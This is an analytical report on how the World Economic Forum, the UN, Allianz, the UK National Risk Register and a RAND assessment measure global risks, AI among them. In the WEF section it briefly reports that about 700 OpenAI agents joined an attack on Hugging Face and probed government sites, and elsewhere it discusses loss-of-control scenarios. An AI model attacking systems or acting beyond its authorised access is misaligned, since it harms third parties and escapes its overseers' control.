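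The 2017 network study models how one risk can trigger another and calculates the probability at which each risk would eventually settle. Between 2013 and 2017, these probabilities generally fell for economic risks, which the study attributes to the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis. They rose significantly for illicit trade, large terrorist attacks and large-scale migration, following Europe's 2015 refugee crisis and a series of terrorist attacks there. These increases are consistent with respondents reacting to the news, but also with respondents correctly noticing that the world had become more dangerous.

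It would be difficult to score the rankings' accuracy because the Forum's definitions seldom make clear whether a risk has happened. Extreme weather, for example, happens every year, and societal polarisation has no start date. The ratings also aren't probabilities, so nobody can check whether events that respondents rated 5 happened more often than those they rated 3. Many entries change or disappear before their ten years are over.

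### The Forum's 20-year retrospective

In the 2025 edition, the Forum calculated the average ten-year rank since 2006 of nearly every risk on the current list, and how much that rank had varied from year to year.

Environmental risks rose the most. Biodiversity loss went from 37th in 2009 to second in 2025, and extreme weather has stayed in the top six since 2014. Armed conflict ranked high on average. Most economic risks ranked below average, apart from debt and asset bubbles. Technological risks were among the most volatile, and the Forum concluded that they "might be the area to watch the most" for surprises. The Forum first separated AI from other technologies in 2024, so AI's average is weak evidence of long-term opinion.

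The retrospective mainly compares respondents' perceptions with earlier ones. It doesn't check which highly ranked risks came true, or which disasters respondents had ranked low. The Forum does claim some success on armed conflict, writing that the invasion of Ukraine and the wars in the Middle East and Sudan "validated" respondents' long-term worries. That claim is fair for the editions that ranked conflict highly, but not for the January 2022 edition.

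A mismatch in dates suggests caution about how the Forum interprets its own data. It links armed conflict's rise from 24th in 2010 to seventh in 2011 partly to the Syrian civil war. But the war began in March 2011 and the Forum had published that year's edition in January, so respondents can't have been reacting to it.

The retrospective describes extreme weather as the top long-term risk from 2017 to 2020. It ranked first by likelihood in all four years, but weapons of mass destruction ranked first by impact in three of them and climate action failure in the other. The older ranks must therefore take likelihood into account, even though the Forum labels the whole series as severity. Some of the long-term trends may come from joining the two measures in one series.

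### Do the rankings follow the news?

The ten years covered by the 2015 edition are over, and its rankings have held up well. Respondents ranked interstate conflict first by likelihood and infectious diseases second by impact. The world then had its worst pandemic in a century, and Europe had its largest war since 1945. But later editions ranked both risks lower, with infectious diseases tenth by impact in January 2020 and interstate conflict outside the top ten in January 2022. A government that kept using the 2015 rankings would have been better prepared for both events than one that switched to the new rankings each year.

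This suggests that worry rises after a crisis and fades before the next one, as it would if people judged risks partly by how easily they could recall examples. Concern about trade also responds to events. Geoeconomic confrontation ranked 14th among risks for the next two years in the 2024 edition, ninth in 2025 and first in 2026, after a year in which governments fought over tariffs.

Responding to events can also be sensible. A trade war that has already started is a better reason to expect economic damage over the next two years than one that might start. Recent events are a weaker reason to change ten-year rankings of pandemics and wars, because the underlying danger usually changes more slowly than the news coverage.

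The first argument for the Forum's rankings is that respondents saw the risk of a financial crisis early. They ranked a collapse in asset prices first by impact in January 2007, before the crisis had begun, and again in 2008.

In a press release published by the insurance broker Marsh, the Forum also said that it had been highlighting the risk of a pandemic since 2006. It said in 2021 that the report's first edition had described a "lethal flu" that would spread through global travel and harm tourism, manufacturing and supply chains. The 2007 edition included a pandemic scenario in which "infodemics", or waves of false information, made matters worse. Emilio Granados Franco, the report's lead author at the time of the Covid-19 pandemic, told GARP's *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert* that the 2016 edition had warned that Ebola would not be the last pandemic.

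Some of these warnings were specific, but each edition discusses dozens of dangers, so after almost any disaster the Forum could find a passage that mentioned it. The rankings are a harder test because respondents have to choose among risks. They did well on asset prices in 2007, but poorly on the likelihood of a pandemic in 2020 and on war in 2022. Three cases are too few to judge the rankings, particularly since other people might choose different ones.

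The Forum usually defends its rankings by saying that it doesn't make predictions. If so, they are best read as a record of what worried the Forum's network in a particular autumn. That record can still help governments, for example by showing which dangers leaders have stopped thinking about. In its 2021 edition, the Forum warned against "planning for the last crisis rather than anticipating the next", but its respondents ranked infectious diseases first by impact.

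### AI's two-year rank after the first year

AI's 30th place in the two-year ranking is based on answers respondents gave in August and September 2025. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. By late September, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

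These events make 30th place look too low, but they don't prove it wrong. The Forum's standard for a global risk is harm to a significant share of the world's people, economy or natural resources, and the attack did not cause that much harm. The two-year period also has at least a year left. It ends in autumn 2027 if counted from when respondents answered, or in early 2028 if counted from when the Forum published the results.

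If the Forum keeps to its usual calendar, it will publish its next ranking in January 2027, and its respondents will have seen these events. A large rise in AI's two-year rank would be further evidence that recent news influences their answers, though it might also make the ranking more accurate.

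## Surveys by the United Nations and by insurers

On 14 January 2026 the World Economic Forum and the German insurer Allianz published risk rankings. The Forum ranked AI 30th of 33 risks for severity over two years, but fifth over ten. Allianz ranked it second among companies' concerns for the year ahead, according to Business Wire's *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026* (2026). An earlier United Nations (UN) survey, which looked ahead to 2050, ranked AI 17th of 28. The same views about AI could have produced all three results, because the Forum asked about harm to the world, Allianz asked what worries companies, and the UN combined likelihood with severity.

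### How the UN measures importance

The *UN Global Risk Report* (2024) takes its date from its survey, which ran from February to May 2024. The United Nations told respondents to expect the results before a summit that September but published them in July 2025, when the answers were more than a year old.

UN staff and their partners began with more than 100 risks from over 40 risk reports. The Pardee Center for International Futures at the University of Denver reviewed the literature on each risk and estimated how likely it was to occur by 2050. The UN used this work to shorten the list to 28 but did not publish the estimates. The published rankings are based on the impressions of survey respondents, and the UN told them they needed no specialised knowledge of any risk.

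Respondents rated every risk from 1 to 7, once for how likely it was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050 and once for how severe its impacts would be "if they were to occur by 2050". That wording is clearer than the Forum's, because someone who thinks an asteroid strike very unlikely still has to rate the damage it would do.

The UN combines the two ratings into an "importance" score but doesn't give the formula. The scores range from 23.4 to 37.2, which is consistent with multiplying the two ratings, for a maximum of 49. If so, AI's 17th-place score of 31.0 would correspond to about 5.6 on each scale, and the top score, for inaction on climate change, to about 6.1, only half a point higher.

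Multiplying likelihood by severity on seven-point scales is a poor measure of expected loss, because the scales can't represent very small chances or very large harms. Among the invented risks introduced earlier, A is an almost certain loss of 1 million lives and C is a tiny chance of losing 4 billion. A respondent might rate A 7 for likelihood and 3 for severity, and C 1 for likelihood and 7 for severity. A would then score 21 and C only 7, although C has about twice as many expected deaths. Respondents who think AI has a small chance of causing an enormous disaster will have the same trouble expressing that view in this survey.

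The importance score also favours harms that have already begun, since anything happening now is certain to happen by 2050. The United Nations asked separately when each risk would significantly affect a large portion of humanity. 84% of respondents said misinformation was already doing so, more than for any other risk. Inequality, geopolitical tensions, inaction on climate change, and pollution came next. All five ranked in the top seven for importance.

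Some 42% of respondents expected AI to have such an effect within one to seven years, the highest share for any risk, followed by 41% for a new pandemic. Respondents seem to have regarded AI as one of the next big dangers, which helps explain why it ranked only 17th on a measure that gives more weight to present dangers.

### What the UN counts as an AI risk

The UN lists AI together with other "frontier technologies". It defines the risk as adverse effects on societies and ecosystems, "whether intentional or unintentional", from progress in AI and related capabilities. This closely resembles the Forum's definition. The UN consulted the Forum and the reinsurers Swiss Re and Munich Re, so agreement between its survey and theirs is weaker evidence than agreement between independent surveys would be.

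The UN gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples of harm from AI. None of these suggests loss of control or mass death, though a respondent could still have those in mind. As in the Forum's survey, some of the example harms are also listed separately, and misinformation ranked third for importance, 14 places above AI.

The list also splits disease across three entries, one for a new pandemic, one for "biorisks" (outbreaks of natural, accidental or deliberate origin), and one for weapons of mass destruction, which include biological weapons.

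### How prepared institutions seem

The UN also asked how well multilateral institutions could cope with each risk. These are bodies through which governments make decisions together, such as the UN itself. Respondents rated these institutions from 1 to 7 on three abilities: identifying a risk before it becomes a serious threat, reducing the chance that it happens, and limiting the damage if it does. The preparedness score is the average of the three ratings.

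AI scored 4.1 for preparedness, the eighth-lowest of the 28 risks, which averaged 4.3. Almost all of the gap came from identification, where AI scored 4.2 and the average risk 4.7. AI was within 0.1 points of the average on reducing the chance of harm and on limiting the damage. Respondents thought international institutions would be slow to notice a danger from AI, but about as able to deal with it as with other risks.

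The average preparedness rating for AI was about 0.2 points below the overall average, a gap too small to support much of a conclusion. Each person answered the preparedness questions for only five randomly chosen risks, so only about 200 people would have rated AI. If their ratings typically varied by 1.5 points, sampling error alone could move AI's average by about 0.2 points in either direction.

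Preparedness scores may also reflect how much institutions do about a problem more than how well they do it. Inaction on climate change received the highest preparedness score, 4.8, even though 70% of respondents thought it was already doing serious harm. The UN links institutions' strength in identifying risks to global data and to forums such as those on climate. Respondents may have given governments credit for decades of climate negotiations. AI had far fewer forums of this kind in early 2024, so a low score was likely whether or not the existing ones worked.

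The question also leaves out national governments, companies and independent researchers, so even excellent safeguards at a national regulator or an AI company shouldn't have affected AI's score.

### The 11 Global Vulnerabilities

The UN plots importance against preparedness and shades the part of the chart where importance is high and preparedness low. It calls the 11 risks there "Global Vulnerabilities". They are:

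- misinformation and disinformation
- AI and frontier technologies, breakdown in cybersecurity, and technology-driven power concentration
- a new pandemic, biorisks, and the mass movement of people
- pollution, natural hazards, biodiversity decline, and shortages of natural resources

The list leaves out inaction on climate change, which ranked first for importance, so a reader who saw only the list would think AI was a higher priority. The scores of some risks on and off the list show how the combination works.

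| Risk | Importance (place) | Preparedness | Global Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 37.2 (1st) | 4.8 | No |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 35.4 (3rd) | 4.0 | Yes |
| Large-scale war | 32.6 (10th) | 4.3 | No |
| Biorisks | 32.3 (11th) | 4.3 | Yes |
| New pandemic | 32.1 (12th) | 4.2 | Yes |
| Breakdown in cybersecurity | 31.7 (14th) | 3.9 | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 (16th) | 4.2 | No |
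| AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 (17th) | 4.1 | Yes |
| Proliferation of non-state actors | 30.8 (18th) | 3.9 | No |
| Technology-driven power concentration | 30.8 (19th) | 4.1 | Yes |
| Space-based event | 23.4 (28th) | 3.6 | No |

Respondents thought institutions were less prepared for a "space-based event", the UN's category for solar storms and asteroid strikes, than for any other risk, but they also ranked it last for importance. The UN needed both measures because respondents did not always think a risk was important when institutions were poorly prepared for it.

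The UN can't have chosen its 11 risks solely by favoring higher importance and lower preparedness scores. It left out non-state actors, such as terrorist and criminal groups, but included technology-driven power concentration, which ranked one place lower for importance and which respondents thought institutions were better prepared for. The UN gives no cut-off for either score. It may have preferred risks that formed a group within one category, since AI, cybersecurity and power concentration make up its "technological cluster".

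AI was also close to the boundary. Its scores differ by 0.1 points on each measure from those of weapons of mass destruction, which the UN left out. Its place among the 11 therefore depends partly on the UN's judgement about where to set the boundary.

The UN also asked respondents to choose and rank the five risks that multilateral institutions should put first between now and 2050. The answers might have shown their priorities more directly, but the UN does not publish a ranking based on them. It does describe the scoring, which gave five points to a first choice and one to a fifth.

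### Who answered, and where AI ranked higher

The UN received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111. It removed most of the others because nearly half the survey or more was unfinished. The remaining respondents came from 136 countries, by the UN's count. They included 436 risk experts and academics, 387 people from civil society organisations, 106 from companies, 86 UN employees and 83 official representatives of member states. Each state was allowed one response.

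Europe and North America supplied 46% of the responses, compared with 56% in the Forum's latest survey. Sub-Saharan Africa supplied 20%, more than three times its share of the Forum's respondents, so the UN ranking reflects African opinion better than the Forum's does. Eastern and South-Eastern Asia supplied only 8%, although more than a quarter of the world's people live there.

AI ranked in the top ten in two of the seven regions: Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and North Africa and Western Asia. It missed the top ten in Europe and North America, which supplied 514 responses. The two regions most worried about AI supplied only 161, or 14% of the total, so their concern had little effect on the global result. Giving each region equal weight might have raised AI's rank, but it would have given Oceania's 27 respondents as much influence as the 514 from Europe and North America.

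Rankings of pandemics also varied by region. Respondents in Sub-Saharan Africa ranked a new pandemic higher than respondents anywhere else, and it also made the top ten in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. Neither a pandemic nor biorisks made the top ten in Europe and North America, even though COVID-19 had begun only four years earlier.

### What the UN has at stake

The Secretary-General's office developed the report, with money from Finland, Germany, Norway, Portugal and Singapore. The UN recruited civil society respondents from organisations with formal UN status and business respondents from its Global Compact, a network of companies that work with it. When it asked what would reduce the risks, the most common answer, by a wide margin, was joint action by several governments. People with ties to the UN are more likely than others to give that answer, which benefits the UN.

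The preparedness scores are easier to trust in this respect, because they don't make the UN look good. Still, the UN presents them as a reason to strengthen multilateral institutions. A critic could use them to argue for other solutions, such as agreements among the few countries that have leading AI companies.

The UN also wrote four scenarios for the years to 2050, each built around one of the vulnerabilities. For the technological group, it chose a cybersecurity breakdown, which governments and companies fix within hours. AI appears in the scenarios mainly as a useful tool, and none of them depends on a failure of AI itself. In the worst future, countries with AI and satellite data use them to protect their people from a changing climate, while other countries can't.

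The Secretary-General ended with three commitments: a team to deal with misinformation, standard procedures for complex global shocks, and a second survey by December 2026. None was specific to AI. The survey is more useful as a record of where people who deal with international institutions think those institutions fall short than as a guide to which threat is largest.

### AI in the UN's 2026 survey

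The second survey appeared on 15 September 2026. *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the UN collected about 1,300 responses between 19 February and 24 April. According to the United Nations, the responses came from 155 countries, and concern about AI and frontier technologies "rose sharply". Inaction on climate change still ranked first in importance.

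allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) reports that AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that AI also fell to 24th of 28 in the preparedness ranking. That makes it the fifth-least prepared-for risk, compared with eighth-least in 2024. Cybersecurity ranked 26th and power concentration 22nd. The survey closed in April, before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack can't have affected these results.

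Pandemics and biorisks, by contrast, fell in importance more than any other risks, and both dropped out of the top ten in every region. The UN attributes this to a shift of attention six years after COVID-19. Concern about them also faded in the Forum's rankings after the pandemic.

The report warns that environmental risks that fell in the ranking have become less visible but no less dangerous, and that problems with less attention often lose funding. The same warning applies to pandemics. Attention may also have raised concern about AI, which gets far more of it than in early 2024. AI systems have become much more capable since then too, so some of the extra worry is probably justified, but a perception survey can't separate the effect of greater attention from that of greater capability.

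Respondents again ranked inaction on climate change first for importance, although the headline of allAfrica's article puts major war first among the world's fears. War's much-quoted climb of 16 places was in the ranking for imminence, meaning how soon people expect it. Some 36% expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76% within seven. There is a fair case for calling war the leading worry, because it was the only risk in the top six for importance, imminence, lack of preparedness and connections with other risks, but the importance ranking alone doesn't support that conclusion.

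### What the Allianz Risk Barometer asks

The Allianz Risk Barometer covers dangers to companies. For the 2026 edition, Allianz (2026) asked 3,338 risk management experts from 97 countries and territories about the most important corporate concerns for the year ahead. An event that bankrupted a thousand firms could rank high in such a survey even if it killed nobody.

Allianz's *Identifying the major business risks for 2026* (2026) ranks cyber incidents first for the fifth year in a row, with 42% of responses, their highest share ever. AI rose from tenth to second with 32%. Business interruption, which includes supply chain failures, came third with 29%, its first time outside the top two, according to Insurance Business' *AI vaults to second-biggest business threat in Allianz Risk Barometer* (2026).

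Those three shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could name more than one risk. About 1,070 of the roughly 3,340 respondents named AI. Cyber's ten-point lead over AI is large, but only about 100 more people named AI than business interruption.

Pandemics and climate change ranked outside the top three. Natural catastrophes, many of which climate change makes worse, fell to fifth. The UN's respondents put inaction on climate change first and AI 17th, but they were looking ahead to 2050 and considering humanity as a whole. A risk manager responsible for one company over the next 12 months may reasonably worry more about a new computer system than about a slow rise in temperature.

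### Why AI ranks so high for companies

Allianz gives "implementation challenges, liability exposures, misinformation / disinformation" as examples of the risks in its AI category. A bank might spend heavily on an AI system that never works, or an airline might have to pay customers after its chatbot misled them about refunds. Either could be among a company's worst problems of the year without doing measurable harm to the world.

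Allianz's AI category includes misinformation, which probably raises AI's rank in its survey. The UN and the Forum list misinformation as a separate risk, and it ranks well above AI in the UN's importance list and the Forum's two-year list. Someone who fears a fake video of a company's chief executive can choose AI in Allianz's survey but would be more likely to choose misinformation in the other two.

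The category also overlaps with cyber incidents, which Allianz calls "closely linked" to AI. For example, an attack in which criminals use AI to write a convincing email and then lock a company's files belongs to both categories. Since respondents could name more than one risk, this overlap may have raised the results for both.

AI's jump of eight places in one year makes more sense as a change in business risk than in the chance of a world catastrophe, because a company's exposure grows as it uses AI more. Allianz connects the jump with faster adoption during 2025. Engineering News' *Cyber risks remain top business risk* (2026) describes the resulting dangers as operational, legal and reputational. AI was among the top five risks in every region and in almost every industry Allianz analysed, so the concern extends well beyond technology companies.

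Close to half of the same respondents told Allianz that AI brings their industry more benefits than risks, and only a fifth thought the opposite. A firm can expect a technology to make money and still spend much of the year managing what could go wrong with it, so AI's second place doesn't mean that respondents think companies would be better off without it.

AI ranked lower in the Forum's survey of executives, where it was among the top five risks in only 20 of 116 economies. The two surveys reached different people at different times, but an executive could easily rank AI higher as a danger to the company than to the country.

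Allianz's corporate insurance business compiles the Barometer, as Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber and AI Top 2026 Business Risks* (2026) notes. It sells cover to companies like those in the survey, and executives who learn that their peers fear AI may buy more cover. Allianz therefore has a reason to publicise rising risks, and the slides it published with the results end with a list of contacts under the words "We are happy to help". But it also has to pay claims, so it would lose money if it misjudged which risks were coming.

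The Barometer is useful for learning what companies are preparing for and for tracking how quickly AI has become an ordinary business problem. It is a poor source on catastrophic risk because companies mostly insure against losses they expect to survive. Insurance would not help a firm after a catastrophe that wiped out its customers, staff and insurer, so even a risk manager who feared such an outcome would have little reason to name it.

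## The United Kingdom's National Risk Register

British officials have to describe an event before they estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, whereas survey respondents can call a risk severe without saying what would happen. The officials record their full results in the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified. The public version is the National Risk Register, and the government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026.

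Officials mainly score harm to Britain, even when the event happens abroad. A famine that killed 10 million people overseas could therefore score lower than a long power cut at home, so the register is a poor guide to the worst threats to humanity. Its advantage over the surveys is that readers can see what each score refers to.

### How officials score a risk

Each risk has an owner, usually the department that deals with the subject day to day. The owner writes the reasonable worst-case scenario and estimates its likelihood and impact. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), panels of scientific and technical experts, each with an independent chair, then review the work. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) asks reviewers to point out uncertainty and help resolve inconsistent scores. Departments need this check because one might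 exaggerate a risk to win funding, or play down a risk it had neglected.

Under internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), risk owners should choose a "challenging yet plausible" version of each risk, so that officials don't compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

Risk owners estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts. For floods, officials can use past records and computer models. For terrorism and cyber attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability, and express the result as a percentage.

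Impact covers seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. Officials score each from 0 to 5, then combine the scores into one. These are the bands for likelihood and for two of the many measures of impact:

| Score | Chance within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
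| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The register scores each risk separately for likelihood and impact, then uses the two scores to place it on a five-by-five grid. The death and cost bands come from the 2025 edition, but they match a "moderate" score in the 2026 edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* explains that score as up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

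The two time periods make the grid harder to read. A likelihood score of 4 means a 5–25% chance over five years for a flood, but over two years for a cyber attack. If the risk is constant over time, that is roughly 1–6% a year for the flood and 2.5–13% a year for the attack. Two risks in the same column can therefore differ more than twofold in yearly likelihood, even if officials gave them the same percentage.

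### The pandemic entry

The Department of Health and Social Care is responsible for the pandemic risk. For the 2025 edition, officials based the pandemic scenario on a new respiratory disease, because experts consider that the most likely cause of the next pandemic. They assumed that half the population, about 33.6 million people, would fall ill. If 4% of those people needed hospital care and 2.5% died, there would be about 1.34 million hospital patients and 840,000 deaths. The department cites the same figures in its pandemic preparedness strategy.

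The 2025 edition's figure of 840,000 pandemic deaths is 840 times the minimum for the top impact band. In its guide to the 2026 edition, the UK Government scores a pandemic 5 out of 5 for impact, or "catastrophic", and 4 out of 5 for likelihood, which means a 5–25% chance. Multiplying that likelihood by the 840,000 deaths gives between 42,000 and 210,000 expected deaths over five years. This range is wide, but no one can calculate even a rough death toll from the World Economic Forum's severity scores.

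The death toll depends heavily on officials' assumption that the pandemic is "unmitigated", meaning that neither government measures nor changes in people's behaviour reduce transmission. In a real pandemic, people would probably stay at home and the government would probably act, so the likely toll is lower. For some chemical, biological and radiological attacks, by contrast, officials assume that existing defences will save some of the casualties and limit contamination. This difference in assumptions may partly explain the gap between a pandemic and one of these attacks.

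Before COVID-19, officials planned for influenza. An older entry that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released assumed that up to half the population would have symptoms and up to 750,000 people would die. Officials' latest estimate is only 12% higher, so they had the scale about right, but they had planned for the wrong virus. The government says a plan for influenza should overlap considerably with plans for other diseases that spread through the air, but in the 2025 edition it added variations for a coronavirus, an enterovirus (a usually mild type of virus that can infect the nervous system) and a sexually transmitted infection.

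### Where AI sits

AI has no scenario of its own on the grid because the government treats it as a chronic risk. The register last included chronic risks in 2020. *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023) listed AI, climate change, organised crime and antimicrobial resistance among the risks omitted from the next edition, published in 2023.

The government says that estimating the probability and impact of a single event works less well for chronic risks because they last a long time and affect whole systems. For these risks officials use "futures and systems thinking", imagining how trends might develop and affect one another. In July 2025 the UK Government published the results as the *Chronic risks analysis*, its first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks. AI is in the technology and cyber security theme, along with cyber threats, end-to-end encryption,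 reliance on digital services and the dominance of a few large technology companies.

The 2025 register's two examples of AI risk are an increase in harmful misinformation and, if the country handles the technology badly, a less competitive economy. The Cabinet Office's 2026 progress report adds risks to jobs and warns that convincing fake videos could divide communities and reduce trust in public institutions. It says the *Chronic risks analysis* covers these challenges in more detail. None of these examples is a sudden disaster, which helps explain why officials classify AI as a chronic risk.

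In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government already covered AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which does include loss-of-control scenarios. He gave no scores for them. Five months later the government added seven risks to the National Risk Register, including what Defence Online (2026) describes as cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, but it kept AI as a chronic risk.

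Officials can classify a risk as chronic and still score its sudden forms. The chronic list includes changes in terrorism, animal disease and plant pests, and the register also has scored entries for terrorist attacks, foot and mouth disease and a bacterium that kills plants. Officials could similarly keep AI's gradual effects in the *Chronic risks analysis* and add an emergency scenario to the register, such as one in which operators lose control of an AI system and it disables a payments network.

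Uncertainty alone doesn't explain the omission either. The 2026 edition has a new entry for "digital resilience failure", a mass outage like the one in July 2024 that followed a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. Infosecurity Magazine reports that officials put its likelihood at 1% to over 25%, and its impact at moderate to catastrophic. Those ranges cover nine of the grid's 25 squares. Officials could publish equally wide ranges for AI, and readers would at least know what the officials had considered.

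There are better arguments for leaving AI off the register. Officials have no past AI disaster on which to base a scenario, and a separate entry might lead them to count some emergencies twice. A detailed scenario might also be out of date within a year, but the government now updates its classified assessment as often as necessary, so it could revise the scenario.

### Scored risks that AI could worsen

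Cyber attacks are the clearest example, because AI makes them easier to carry out. Under the scoring method, this would raise the attackers' capability and so the likelihood of an attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the three new entries for attacks on data, water and police systems all have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact.

Readers could easily miss AI's contribution to the published scores. Suppose AI doubled the chance of an attack on the water system from 8% to 16%. Both figures fall in the 5–25% band, so the entry wouldn't move on the grid. A smaller increase, from 4% to 6%, would move it one column to the right. Even when a score changes, readers can't tell how much of the change is due to AI, because the government doesn't publish a separate score that excludes AI.

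The government also combines some of the most sensitive risks and publishes only their average score. The Record, a cyber security news site, noted that cyber attacks on different kinds of infrastructure had a joint impact score of "moderate", although officials considered a total failure of the electricity transmission system catastrophic. A cyber attack might cause such a failure, so someone who read only the cyber entry would underestimate the worst that AI-assisted hackers could do.

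Biological attacks are harder still to find on the grid. In the 2025 edition, officials combined them with chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks, and divided the whole group by size:

| Attack | Likelihood over two years | Average impact |
|---|---|---|
| Larger scale | 1–5% | 5 (catastrophic) |
| Medium scale | 5–25% | 3 (moderate) |
| Smaller scale | 5–25% | 2 (limited) |

The larger biological scenario is the release of an agent outdoors in a city. The entry doesn't mention AI, though AI might help an attacker choose or produce the agent. If AI did help, officials would have reason to raise their estimate of how likely biological attacks are, but the published average likelihood for all larger attacks might hardly change.

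AI could also contribute to at least two other scored risks. The new entry for interference in democracy includes the deterioration of online information, which covers some of the harm from fake videos. Another entry covers a nuclear "miscalculation" between countries other than Britain and its allies, whatever its cause, so it would include one caused by the automated-warning error that the World Economic Forum fears.

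The government deliberately scores consequences instead of causes because it prepares for effects that many emergencies share. Hospitals need generators in a blackout whether a storm, a criminal or an AI system cut the power. This approach works well for responding to emergencies but less well for preventing them. Generators don't stop an attacker from using AI, and a ministry comparing the benefits of AI safety testing with those of flood defences would need to know how much of each scored risk comes from AI.

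On the grid, a pandemic and a national power outage both have an impact score of 5, and the pandemic is more likely. AI has no entry, so a planner can't tell whether it belongs above or below either of them. Officials haven't published any estimate of the danger from AI, but someone who sees no entry might conclude that they consider it small. Climate change has no score of its own either, but it is easier to connect with floods and heatwaves, which have scores. The American assessment by Willis and colleagues, by contrast, treats AI as one of six main threats.

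### Criticisms and later changes

A House of Lords committee on risk assessment reported in 2021, and the Royal Academy of Engineering also reviewed the government's method. Between them, they criticised officials for not looking far enough ahead, neglecting unlikely but extreme events, keeping too much information secret and assessing risks one at a time. The government has since changed its approach in all four areas, but some of the criticism still applies, especially to AI.

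The grid covers at most five years. The government defends the two-year period for malicious risks on the grounds that these threats change quickly. That is reasonable for terrorism, since nobody knows which groups will exist in ten years, but it is a weaker reason to leave out slower dangers, which is how the World Economic Forum's respondents saw AI. The *Chronic risks analysis* covers a longer period, but it uses a different method, so readers can't place its conclusions on the grid.

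The second criticism is that the reasonable worst-case rule excludes extreme events almost by definition. The 2025 register has one scenario for a pandemic that kills 2.5% of those who fall ill and another for an outbreak that kills up to 25%, but in the second the authorities contain the disease after about 2,000 cases. Neither covers a disease that is as deadly as the second and spreads as widely as the first. Such a disease would kill about 8.4 million people in Britain, ten times as many as in the pandemic scenario.

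Leaving out that disease removes the cases that matter most to a government that wants to prevent the worst disasters, though it may be sensible for a hospital deciding how many beds to buy. Even if officials included the disease, its impact score would be 5, the same as for the milder pandemic, because the top band has no upper limit. The bottom likelihood band has no lower limit, so chances of one in 1,000 and one in a million both score 1. Risk C from the invented examples, with its tiny chance of 4 billion deaths, would land in the top left corner of the grid beside far smaller disasters, if officials considered it plausible at all.

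The government has done more to reduce secrecy. In the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015), officials said they had grouped some sensitive risks to avoid revealing their exact positions. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) was the first edition to draw directly on the classified assessment, and in its foreword the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, called it "more transparent than ever". The classified pandemic entry, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, partly supports his claim, because its scenario closely matches the public one.

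In January 2025 the government kept its analysis of chronic risks classified and published only a list of headings, but it published the full document six months later. The groups of sensitive risks remain, and according to the 2026 guide, the government still leaves some highly sensitive areas out of the register. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since a detailed account of how to disable the electricity grid would help an attacker. A likelihood score for loss of control of AI wouldn't obviously help anyone cause it, so security is a weaker reason to keep that score secret.

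The requirement to consider how chronic risks worsen each emergency partly addresses the complaint that officials treat risks one at a time. The 2026 guide also describes how a power failure could disrupt water supplies, communications and transport, and it asks companies to consider how their plans would work if several emergencies happened at once. But each entry on the grid still shows a single risk. A hostile state that used AI to attack power, water and the police on the same day would cause more harm than the three separate scores suggest, because the police and hospitals would be responding while their own systems failed.

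The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also criticised the 2023 edition, saying officials should assess vulnerability as well as likelihood, including how quickly a danger could develop, how well existing safeguards work and whether there is a good crisis plan. The government says it now assesses preparedness continuously, but the grid still shows only likelihood and impact. A vulnerability score might be easier to produce for AI than a likelihood score. Officials may never agree on the chance that an AI system escapes human control, but they could find out whether anyone in government would notice, who would have the authority to shut the system down and how long that would take.

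## RAND's assessment for the United States government

The assessment that Congress ordered in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers six threats, including AI, which is far fewer than the British register covers. Willis and colleagues didn't rank the six and argued against using probability as the main way to compare them.

### What Congress ordered

Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored the Act as a separate bill in June 2022. It did not advance beyond the Senate's calendar, according to LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), but Congress included a revised version in that year's defence authorisation bill, which became law on 23 December.

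The original bill required the President to deliver the assessment with help from a committee of senior officials. The final law instead gives the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They must work with officials from across the government, including the Pentagon, NASA and the health department. The law gives the Secretary no new powers beyond coordinating this work.

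Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the report to Congress must include:

- expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately
- similar estimates for the most worrying individual threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible"
- a full list of potential threats, even very unlikely ones
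- a forecast, in words and numbers, of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years

Congress gave six examples of such threats: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and "emerging technologies". The list doesn't name AI, but RAND chose to study it as an emerging technology. RAND covered synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, in its chapter on pandemics.

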